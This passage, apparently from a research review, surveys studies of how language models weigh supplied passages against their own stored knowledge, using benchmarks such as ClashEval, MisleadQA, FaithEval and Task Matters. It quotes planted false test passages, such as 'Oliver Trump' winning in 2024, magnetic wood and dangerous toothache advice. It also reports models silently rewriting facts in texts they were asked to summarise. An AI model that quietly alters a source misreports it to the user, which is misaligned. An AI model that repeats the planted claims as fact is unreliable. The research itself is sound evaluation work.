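| Model | No correction | Comparing probabilities | Comparing ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 59.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 64.9% |

The gain does not come only from using closed-book answers more often. When Wu and colleagues restored GPT-4o's closed-book answers at random until it kept its own wrong answers equally often, accuracy was only 57.5%.

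But the correction also increases clinging. For GPT-4o, comparing ranks cut adoption from about 61% to 21% and raised clinging from about 4% to 17%. At those rates, the correction improves accuracy only if the passage is wrong in at least a quarter of the conflicts. In *ClashEval*, the passage is wrong in half of them because the researchers deliberately inserted errors. A system that searches reliable documents could lose accuracy by using the same correction.

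*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for this. The method includes an explicit prior probability that the supplied text is right and expresses each source's influence as a shift in log odds. The paper also reports that a model and the text disagree more when the text is wrong, but that this disagreement can't be used to tell which of the two is mistaken. A system therefore needs some other estimate of how reliable its documents are.

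### Confidence after reading a misleading passage

A correction based on confidence works only if a misled model is less sure of its answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found that a misled model may be more sure. They tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with a correct passage and 15 times with a misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini.

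They then selected the questions that a model had mostly answered correctly closed-book but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. On these questions, all three models' uncertainty scores became more concentrated at low values, although uncertainty should have risen if the models had detected the conflict. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B named Joe Biden as US president closed-book. When told that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him instead and gave its answer higher scores.

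Such certainty is hard to justify under the odds rule. With two possible answers, moving from 95% confidence in the true answer to 95% confidence in the false one would require evidence that favors the false answer by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, and one unsourced passage is rarely that reliable.

However, Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the raw scores that a model gives to its most likely next tokens, so their uncertainty scores are not probabilities that an answer is true. Their comparison also used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each response. When a model copies a name from the prompt, its uncertainty about the next word can be very low even if its uncertainty about who is president is not. This may also be why comparing ranks worked better in *ClashEval* than comparing raw probabilities.

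### Facts on which stored knowledge is divided

The odds rule also seems to imply that a model should be easy to persuade when it has stored several competing answers, but Augenstein describes evidence against this in her lecture. Researchers call this situation intra-memory conflict. It may arise when training text gives different answers about a fact that has changed over time or that people dispute.

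In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on 2,500 static facts, 2,495 facts that change over time and 694 disputed facts. They identified changing facts by counting edits in Wikidata, a public database, and disputed facts by finding reversed edits to controversial Wikipedia articles. Each question came with two passages that supported different answers. For static and changing facts, one passage was the original and the other was a copy with the answer replaced.

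The models switched to the passage's answer most often when the fact was static. Llama 2 did so in 78.4% of cases for static facts, 63.8% for disputed facts and 61.0% for changing facts. The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen2.

The researchers also defined a persuasion score for how far a passage shifts a model's answers. They sampled ten answers with the passage and ten without, and grouped answers with the same meaning. The score is

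persuasion score = average divergence between each group without the passage and each group with it

The divergence is zero when two groups have identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. A high score means a passage had a large effect, whether or not the effect was an improvement. For Llama 2, the average score was 6.87 for static facts, 6.59 for changing ones and 5.60 for disputed ones.

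The variety in a model's closed-book answers did not predict this score. For Llama 2 on changing facts, the correlation was 0.003. The number of edits was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, but several predictors together explained only about 14% of the variation in whether the model was persuaded.

These results do not necessarily contradict the odds rule, which compares two particular answers. A model can spread its probability over several answers and still give the passage's answer a very low probability. Marjanović and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave the passage's answer a lower probability before it read the passage when the fact was changing or disputed. A single passage is also weaker evidence about a changing fact, because it may be out of date. The models' closed-book accuracy was only 7% to 13% on static and changing facts, so the test provides little evidence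 about when a model gives up a correct answer.

The link with edits may also depend on the type of fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* examined 450 subjects, mostly with stable facts such as who directed a film, and found that the number of page views predicted resistance but the number of edits did not.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of *ClashEval* on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer experiments have tested the effects of implausibility and prior knowledge separately.

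Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested GPT-5.2 in a later version of *Task Matters*. They selected questions to which a model consistently gave the same answer, then told it to answer from its own knowledge regardless of what the passage said. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported it, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contrary claim and 71.8% when the contrary claim was implausible. For example, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

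Implausibility clearly still made GPT-5.2 less likely to adopt a passage's answer. But the 33.7% does not measure how often it kept true answers, because the questions had more than one acceptable answer and the plausible passages came from existing sources. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write the implausible passages, so the two kinds may also have differed in style.

*Three Regimes* estimated prior knowledge from page views, a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. When the prompt stated a false answer before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it for 100% of the least-viewed subjects and 98.7% of the most-viewed. When the model's own answer appeared earlier in the conversation, the rates were 95.3% and 71.7%. GPT-5.5 showed nearly the same pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer about 95% of the time even for the most-viewed subjects.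 These rates include questions that the models had answered wrongly closed-book. Even so, strong prior knowledge evidently helped Claude and GPT-5.5 resist the false answer much more when their own answer was in the conversation.

*FutureBench* is closer to *ClashEval* because it separates known from unknown facts. The table shows how often models adopted a false answer about events before their training cutoff. The standard prompt already warned models that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer they believed.

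| Model | Unknown facts, standard prompt | Known facts, standard prompt | Known facts, told to check the passage | Known facts, warned and told to prefer own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6% | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.8% | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0% | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4% | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |

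On known facts with the standard prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers about half as often as GPT-4o did in *ClashEval*. The comparison is rough because *ClashEval*'s standard prompt contained no warning and many of its alterations were absurd, while nearly all the false passages in *FutureBench* were fluent and plausible.

The checking prompt, which also told models to treat the passage as their main source, more than doubled the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted false answers. The last prompt lowered this rate in every model and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. It worked less well on events after the training data ended, where o4-mini had little knowledge of its own to use instead of the passage. Lai and Huang found that o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers about these events, and that its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

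## False, out-of-scope and correct passages side by side in MisleadQA

A search often returns several passages, so a model may read a correct passage next to a misleading one. In *MisleadQA* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues tested false and out-of-scope passages, with and without a correct passage beside them. Out-of-scope passages are true of a different year, place or subject.

### A minimum wage in Nebraska

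One question asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. It comes with three passages:

- The correct passage gives the 1997 wage as $4.25.
- The false passage is the same sentence with $5.15 in place of $4.25.
- The out-of-scope passage gives the wage on January 1, 1998, which really was $5.15.

Both misleading passages therefore support the same wrong answer. The model must choose from $4.25, $5.15, two other amounts and "Insufficient information". The prompt contains the question, the options and then any passages, with no instructions on how to use them.

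Of the 959 questions, 400 are about minimum wages, and their out-of-scope passages are about another year or state. Another 367 are general questions whose answers depend on the time or place, such as who was prime minister of India on a given date. The remaining 192 are about people, places or things that share a name. For example, Ohio has an Adams Township in Clinton County, with 2,091 people in 2010, and another in Coshocton County, with 790. Human reviewers checked 150 of the questions and confirmed a fault in only one.

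### Misleading passages on their own

The table gives the adoption rates of the six open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained the correct passage.

| Model | Out-of-scope passage alone | False passage alone | Correct passage, then false | False passage, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 63.7% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 70.9% | 0.4% | 51.5% |
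| Qwen3 32B | 24.6% | 85.4% | 3.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1% | 77.8% | 5.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4% | 77.9% | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.8% | 76.7% | 7.2% | 30.3% |
| Average | 29.3% | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

On average, the false passage alone led models to the wrong answer about two and a half times as often as the out-of-scope passage did. OLMo 2, however, adopted the answer from both at nearly the same rate. Without OLMo 2, the average rate for the out-of-scope passage falls to 20.6%.

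With the out-of-scope passage, the six models kept the correct answer 56.8% of the time and chose "Insufficient information" 12.2% of the time. With the false passage, they kept the correct answer 17.9% of the time.

The rates also varied greatly with the type of question.

| Type of question | Correct closed-book, by model | Out-of-scope passage alone | False passage alone | False and correct passages |
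|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, other year | 73–95 of 200 | 35.91% | 98.48% | 36.05% |
| Minimum wage, other state | 66–96 of 200 | 30.97% | 99.57% | 33.86% |
| General, other time | 74–110 of 183 | 28.00% | 82.52% | 18.04% |
| General, other place | 133–156 of 184 | 7.59% | 37.32% | 4.15% |
| Shared name | 42–73 of 192 | 73.62% | 94.74% | 29.83% |

Many of the correct closed-book answers to the shared-name questions were probably lucky guesses. Picking at random from the four possible answers would get 48 of the 192 questions right, and the tested models got 42 to 73. Their high adoption rates on these questions therefore don't show that they gave up something they knew. Models resisted best on the general questions about places, most of which they had answered correctly on their own. The odds rule predicts this if stored knowledge was stronger there, though the types of question also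 differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test, with three orders of the options, on a sample of 200 questions. Lucky guesses should be rarer among the questions that passed. Counting only those questions cut adoption of the false passage's answer from 71.1% to 55.3%, and adoption of the out-of-scope answer from 27.7% to 18.4%. The main results therefore probably overstate how often models abandoned real knowledge, but models still adopted more than half of the false answers on the questions that passed.

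Adopting an out-of-scope answer can also be a reasonable guess. A minimum wage often stays the same for several years, so a model without a reliable answer for 1997 could use the 1998 figure as evidence. The population of a different township provides no such evidence.

### Judging whether a passage applies

A model might choose $5.15 because it hasn't noticed that the passage is about 1998. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the same 200 questions and asked the models in separate conversations whether each passage applied to its question. The models correctly judged that every correct passage and 96% of the false ones applied, since a passage can get the facts wrong and still be about the year in the question. But they recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable, even though each one states its year, place or subject.

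Models chose the out-of-scope answer less often when they recognised that the passage did not apply to the question, but they still sometimes chose it. On questions they had answered correctly closed-book, they did so in 66.1% of cases where they had judged the passage applicable and in 20.3% of cases where they had judged it inapplicable. OLMo 2 accounts for much of the 20.3%, having chosen wrongly in 38 of 61 cases. The rates for the other five models ranged from 6.9% to 18.8% and averaged about 12%.

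As in TrapQA, models failed to use something they could state when asked directly. However, a model that judged that a passage did not apply in one conversation may not have made the same judgement while answering in another.

### Adding the correct passage

The correct passage alone raised average accuracy on all 959 questions from 47.9% to 98.7%. On the questions that models had answered correctly both closed-book and with this passage, adding the correct passage to the out-of-scope one cut adoption from 29.2% to 0.9%, and adding it to the false one cut adoption from 75.4% to 21.0%. The two-passage figures are averages over both passage orders.

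Correct text therefore almost cancelled the effect of the out-of-scope passage, but only partly cancelled that of the false one. This makes sense, because Nebraska's wage can be $4.25 in 1997 and $5.15 in 1998, so a model that has both facts only needs to match the year. But the wage can't be both amounts on the same day, so the false passage contradicts the correct one. Neither names a source, so a model has only its stored knowledge to decide between them.

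Under the odds rule, two equally credible passages should cancel out and leave the model's original answer in place. Models came closest to this on the general questions about places, where they adopted the false answer only 4.2% of the time. They did so about 35% of the time on the minimum-wage questions. Many of their original answers to those questions were probably lucky guesses, with little stored knowledge to favor the correct answer over the false one.

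The order of the passages mattered, although the odds rule implies that it shouldn't. Models adopted the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false passage did. All six models showed this effect. The order made much less difference with the out-of-scope passage, where the rates were 0.5% and 1.4%. A search system that ranks results by relevance could therefore cause errors by putting a false passage first, even if the correct one comes next.

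### The first passage or the nearest one

*MisleadQA* puts the passages after the question and the options, so the first passage is also the closest to the question. The results therefore cannot show whether models favour that passage because it comes first or because it is closest. A version with the question at the end would be needed to separate the two explanations.

The test also covers a narrow range of models and passages. The models have 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. Each passage makes a single claim, usually in a sentence or two. A longer, better-argued falsehood may be more persuasive, as the experiments with fluent false passages showed.

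Longer documents also produce an order effect. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, using web pages that supported the right or wrong answer.

| Documents in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% |

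The pair of documents was no more useful than no documents when the correct one came first, and it was harmful when the incorrect one came first. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3 8B answered "yes" with the correct document first and "no" with the incorrect one first, each with a probability of nearly 100%. The order effect ranged from 19.3 percentage points for Phi-4 to 2.1 for Qwen3.5 9B, and the 2.1-point effect is small enough to be due to chance. But in this test, too, the question came before the documents.

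In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the question after the evidence, so the first piece of evidence was furthest from it. Their ContextConflict test includes tasks where models summarise several pieces of evidence that disagree or describe different people with the same name. They estimated how much each piece contributed to a summary by removing pieces in different combinations and measuring how much this lowered the probability a small language model gave the summary.

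For Llama 3.1 8B, the first piece of evidence contributed 69% of the total in the shared-name tasks, where an equal share would be about a third. It contributed 35% to 38% in the other two kinds of summary, where an equal share would be about a fifth. It still contributed the most after the researchers shuffled the evidence.

This suggests that being read first is itself an advantage. But the finding concerns contributions to a summary, and may not apply when a model chooses between two contradictory answers. The model that scored the contributions may also favour early text, although its scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

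Not every model favours the first passage. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B kept its original answer much more often when the passage supporting that answer came second. *Lost at the End* (2026) cites another report that this model favours later text, but found that three other models were 5.2 to 7.4 points more accurate when the passage containing the answer came first than when it came last.

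Prompt layout also matters. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that the order effect in Gemma 4 varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headings and how much text the two passages shared. When order and the description of the source favoured different answers, the description had about four times as much influence. The 34-point difference in *MisleadQA* is therefore specific to its models and prompt.

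The effect of evidence order may also be smaller in reasoning models. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that these models were generally less sensitive to the order of correct and conflicting evidence, and that OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable.

### Contradictions that require reasoning

ContextConflict also includes questions with a single correct answer, which Yang and colleagues used to test larger commercial models. The full set has 5,781 items, most from existing collections. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of contradiction.

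| Model | False evidence | Conflicting chains of reasoning | Facts that changed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54.6% | 44.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 42.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0% | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 24.8% | 19.5% |

One example with false evidence includes a correct statement that activating an enzyme with the drug metformin reduces lung scarring in mice. Two fabricated statements in the same scientific style contradict it. The expected answer follows the correct statement, but a model that hasn't already learned the result has little basis for choosing it over the two false ones.

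For some reasoning questions, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the correct response is to recognise this. For example, the expected answer to whether the Czech conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music is "Uncertain". According to one statement, people who write books on musical practice are often enthusiastic about music, but according to another, interest in religious chant can be purely historical.

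These scores can't be converted into adoption rates, because Yang and colleagues don't report how the models answered without the misleading evidence. Some questions are also flawed. One asks which university a man attended in 2030, and the expected answer is the university where he was working as a researcher. GPT-5 also wrote much of the conflicting evidence, so its lead on false evidence is hard to interpret.

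Models may notice contradictions even when they perform poorly. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, and for most types of conflict these could reliably tell contradictory from consistent evidence. However, the researchers had made the consistent versions by removing some of the evidence, so the classifiers may have relied partly on length. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models detected conflicts between documents in over 89.8% of cases, but were still less likely to change their answers when the evidence confirming those answers came first.

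Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the advantage of early evidence by shifting the model's internal activity, while it was answering, towards the average produced by reading each piece of evidence separately. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on facts that changed over time from 19.5% to 38.7%, but raised GPT-OSS 20B's only from 63.2% to 64.1%. Llama's improvement is consistent with the order of evidence being part of the problem, though the shift may have changed other things too.

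### What instructions to abstain cost

A simpler remedy is to tell models which text to use. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to answer only from passages that apply to the question, and not to correct those passages with outside knowledge. If no passage applied, or the applicable ones contradicted each other, models were supposed to choose "Insufficient information". The table shows the average results with and without this instruction.

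| Passages in the prompt | Correct answers | Misleading answer chosen | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| False only | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Correct only | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| False and correct | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

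The instruction halved how often models adopted out-of-scope answers, but mainly by making them abstain. For each wrong answer it prevented, models gave about 3.5 fewer correct ones. They were following the instruction, which ruled out answering from memory. The instruction also required them to accept the false passage when it was the only applicable one, as some tests of faithfulness do.

The fall in accuracy with correct text is harder to justify, because the instruction still allowed the correct answer. Most of the additional errors were wrong choices rather than abstentions. Qwen3 8B, at 77.9%, and Qwen3 14B, at 81.3%, accounted for most of the fall, while the other four models stayed at 93% or higher. Given contradictory passages, Gemma 3 abstained as instructed 99.4% of the time, but Qwen3 32B did so only 7.2% of the time.

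Commercial models can also lose correct answers this way. The checking prompt in *FutureBench*, which told models to treat the passage as their main source, cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5% on events before its training data ended. GPT-5.1 abstained on nearly all of the questions it no longer answered correctly. Lai and Huang found 186 questions that GPT-5.1 had originally answered correctly with either the true or the false passage, but on which the checking prompt made it adopt the false passage's answer and decline to answer from the true one. The prompt with a warning and a preference for the model's own knowledge restored both correct answers on 184 of these questions.

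To find out which part of the checking prompt was responsible, one test gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On events after the training data ended, all five models tested then adopted false answers more often. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3%, and adding the request for a check lowered it only to 95.6%. The prompts also differed in other wording, but the results suggest that the problem was the priority given to the passage rather than the request to check it.

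### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Models are much better at abstaining when the prompt lacks an answer than when it contains a false one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, showed this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five passages. None gave the answer in the missing condition, and one gave a false answer in the misleading condition. For example, a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" came with a passage that named Anne Archer in place of the real singer, Tami Lynn.

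When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions in the missing condition, but 41.6% in the misleading one. Asking them to reason first lowered the second figure only to 37.8%. This is unsurprising, because the false passage contains enough information to answer the question.

Setiawan tested five methods, which together produced 2,350 answers in the misleading condition, not counting abstentions. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 4.3% were correct and the rest were wrong in some other way. Abstentions made up about 70% of all responses, so the models repeated the planted name in about 18% of all responses.

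The 4.3% figure is also a poor measure of resistance. The models could answer only 12% of these questions closed-book, so they rarely had a correct answer to give instead. The prompts also told them to use only the supplied passages, and the test counted any answer as a failure, even a correct one from memory.

Two of the methods used the model's stored knowledge by also asking it the question closed-book, without the passages. The comparison method abstained if this answer differed from the one the model gave with the passages. The contradiction method used a separate program to check whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer, and abstained if one did. Neither method intervened when the model had no confident closed-book answer.

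| Method | Answered with misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check for contradictions | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The last two methods prevented most answers based on misleading text, but they also rejected many correct answers. With correct passages, the comparison method abstained on 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly with the simple instruction to abstain, and the contradiction check abstained on 31.0%.

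Most of the unnecessary abstentions with correct passages seem to come from errors in the models' stored knowledge. Setiawan tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions by replacing the model's closed-book answer in the contradiction check with the true one. These abstentions fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading prompts that the model answered stayed at about 7%. The replacement isn't a practical fix, because a system that already had the true answer wouldn't need to search for it.

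## Tests in which following false text is the right answer

*ClashEval*, *FutureBench* and *MisleadQA* all count a false answer taken from the prompt as an error. Other tests count the same answer as correct because they measure whether a model follows the text in its prompt.

### Magnetic wood in FaithEval

One part of *FaithEval* uses what Ming and colleagues call counterfactual contexts, which contradict common knowledge. In the paper's worked example, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the true answer is that wood is buoyant. The passage describes wood as faintly magnetic and cites 16th-century observations, late 19th-century experiments and Scandinavian shipbuilders as evidence. A model is marked correct only if it answers that wood is magnetic.

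To build this part, the researchers took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and randomly picked one wrong option for each. GPT-4o then wrote several paragraphs containing invented evidence for that option. This produced about 1,000 questions with three to five options each. The researchers prompted the model being tested to give the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context".

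GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when shown a passage with a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. People reached 95% on a sample of the same task. Ming and colleagues treat the gap as a failure of faithfulness. GPT-4o switched to the false answer on between 45% and 49% of the questions it could answer by itself, and each of those switches would count as an error in *ClashEval*.

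Some passages support the planted answer only loosely. The published excerpt about wood never states that magnetism keeps a branch afloat, so a model could choose buoyancy because the passage doesn't answer the question. Ming and colleagues found the exact wording of the planted answer in only 68.9% of the passages. The gap between closed-book and counterfactual scores remained when they used only those passages, so loose support doesn't explain most of the gap.

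The 18 models in the original test date from September 2024 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. Larger models were often less faithful. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo ranked first and second closed-book but 17th and 18th with the false passages. Phi-3 mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, rose from eighth to first, and Mistral 7B rose from last to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, ranking third closed-book and second with the false passages.

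*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) gives scores for some later models.

| Model | Answers that follow the false passage |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% |
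| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.2% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, *FaithEval* scores fall steadily as the models get larger. This is probably mainly because smaller models have less stored knowledge that could contradict the passage, rather than because they are more obedient. Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points, which *FaithEval* counts as an improvement even though the model gave more false answers.

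There seem to be no published scores on this part of *FaithEval* for the leading models of late 2026. Some developers leave it out. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal work, uses only the other two parts, in which the passage lacks the answer or two documents disagree. Lawyers often face both situations, but they have little use for a model that accepts a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic.

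GPT-4o appears to resist false text in *FaithEval*, but in *ClashEval* it adopted 60.8% of the false answers, nearly the highest rate of the six models. The two results are compatible, because the odds rule predicts more resistance where stored knowledge is stronger. *FaithEval* asks about school science, where GPT-4o's stored knowledge is very strong, while *ClashEval* asks about drug doses and old sports records. GPT-4o's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with, and many of those in *FaithEval* were smaller and had less stored knowledge.

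Training can also easily produce a high score. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a way to train models to reuse the wording of the supplied text. Starting from 365 question-and-passage pairs, this method brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score to 92.8%, almost twice GPT-4o's. According to the paper's ethics statement, such a model may reproduce incorrect source material word for word. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same standard to real tables in which one or two cells have false values. Its system scored 100% on a small set of claims, meaning it accepted every planted value.

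### Five tasks built from the same facts

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues argue that the effect of a conflict between a passage and a model's stored answer depends on what the task requires. They used the same facts in five tasks. In one example, the question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's stored answer is fishing, but the passage says that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. The table shows the correct response in each task when the two conflict, and the scores of Qwen2.5 7B across all questions.

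| Task | Knowledge required | Expected answer | Passage agrees with model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | Neither source | The passage's sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | Supplied text | IT, medicine and so on | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Ignore the passage | Stored knowledge | Fishing | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
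| Combine the passage with own knowledge | Both | Both answers | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Answer from two passages | Left open | Both answers | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

The scores for answering only from the passage and for ignoring it are accuracy percentages. The other three are F1 scores, which give partial credit for incomplete answers.

Contradictions did little or no harm to copying. Across the five open-weight models, plausible contradictions changed the copying score by −4 to +12 points, and implausible ones raised it by 3 to 20. Sun and colleagues suggest that absurd statements are easier to pick out. They also told GPT-4o to remove explanations when it wrote the implausible passages, which may have helped by leaving fewer sentences to choose from.

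Misleading text may not lower a model's score when the task doesn't depend on the disputed fact. A model can copy a sentence about the grooves on Phobos, or correct its spelling, without having to establish what made the grooves. A good score on such a task is not evidence that the model detected the falsehood. The copied sentence is still false and could mislead a reader who takes it as the model's own answer.

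All six models did worse on the other tasks when the passage contradicted their stored answer. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when it was told to use only the passage and the contradiction was implausible, because it relied on its own knowledge instead. It lost far more when it was told to ignore the passage and the contradiction was plausible, as described above, because it still relied on the passage.

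The same change to a passage can raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation to the plausible passages, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the task of answering only from the passage, but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the task of ignoring it. The explanation made the model follow the passage more often in both tasks, which was scored as correct in the first and wrong in the second.

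More forceful instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Sun and colleagues compared wording such as "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The stronger wording raised Mistral 7B's average score from 45.7 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo 2 7B's from 45.2 to 30.8. Conflicts affected the tasks in much the same way under every wording.

The same difficulty affects models that grade other models' answers. A grader should compare an answer with the reference answer, whether or not the reference is true. In one case, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer was also yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed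 with each other (0.79 compared with 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Silent corrections

GPT-4o objected openly to the toothache advice, but a model can also silently replace a false statement with a true one. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay. The essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary's description is correct, but it misreports the essay, so the teacher never learns of the student's mistake.

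To measure this, the researchers altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise or rephrase them. In one method of altering names, they added random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside BERT and replaced the name with the vocabulary word that most closely matched the result. In the other, they asked a language model for a plausible replacement of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They counted a silent correction when the output contained the original name but not the replacement.

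Most summaries left out most of the names, which makes the reported rates look small. The table therefore also gives silent corrections as a share of the altered names that the summary mentioned in either form. These shares are calculated from the published results.

| Model | BERT replacements: all names | BERT replacements: names mentioned | Model-written replacements: all names | Model-written replacements: names mentioned |
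|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

When a summary mentioned an altered name, GPT-4o silently restored the original about a third of the time with the BERT replacements and a tenth of the time with the model-written ones. The BERT method replaces a name of any length with a single word, so its changes probably read less naturally. As in the early swapped-name tests, clumsy changes seem to make models rely on what they learned in training instead of the text.

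Larger models within a family made more silent corrections, presumably because they knew more of the original facts. Bi and co-authors reported in 2024 that improving a model's factual accuracy can also make it less faithful to supplied text. Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as more robust, but o4-mini had the highest rate in the table.

They also report that GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of names in the first quarter of a text and only 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Much of this difference is because summaries mention early names more often. Among names that the summaries mentioned, the rates were about 41% for the first quarter and 21% for the last. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts instead of summarizing them, and so kept more of the later names, both rates were about 21%.

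The instructions for summarising and rephrasing did not specify how to handle errors in the text. Adding an instruction to use only the knowledge in the text roughly halved the rate of silent corrections in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Some of the original corrections were therefore a reasonable interpretation of the request.

Newer models made few such corrections in a more tightly defined task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. An AI judge rated the sentences' faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true data and 4.44 for data with false values. In one of the rare corrections, Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain from the false 2013 to the correct 1620.

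The models often failed to recognise false data, and even the best classified only 54% of items correctly as true, false or fictional. But large models were almost as faithful to data they had classified as false (4.92) as to data they had classified as true (4.94). Turning data into sentences resembles copying, since the model only has to restate each value. An extra instruction to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference, probably because the original prompt already included an instruction to preserve the data exactly.

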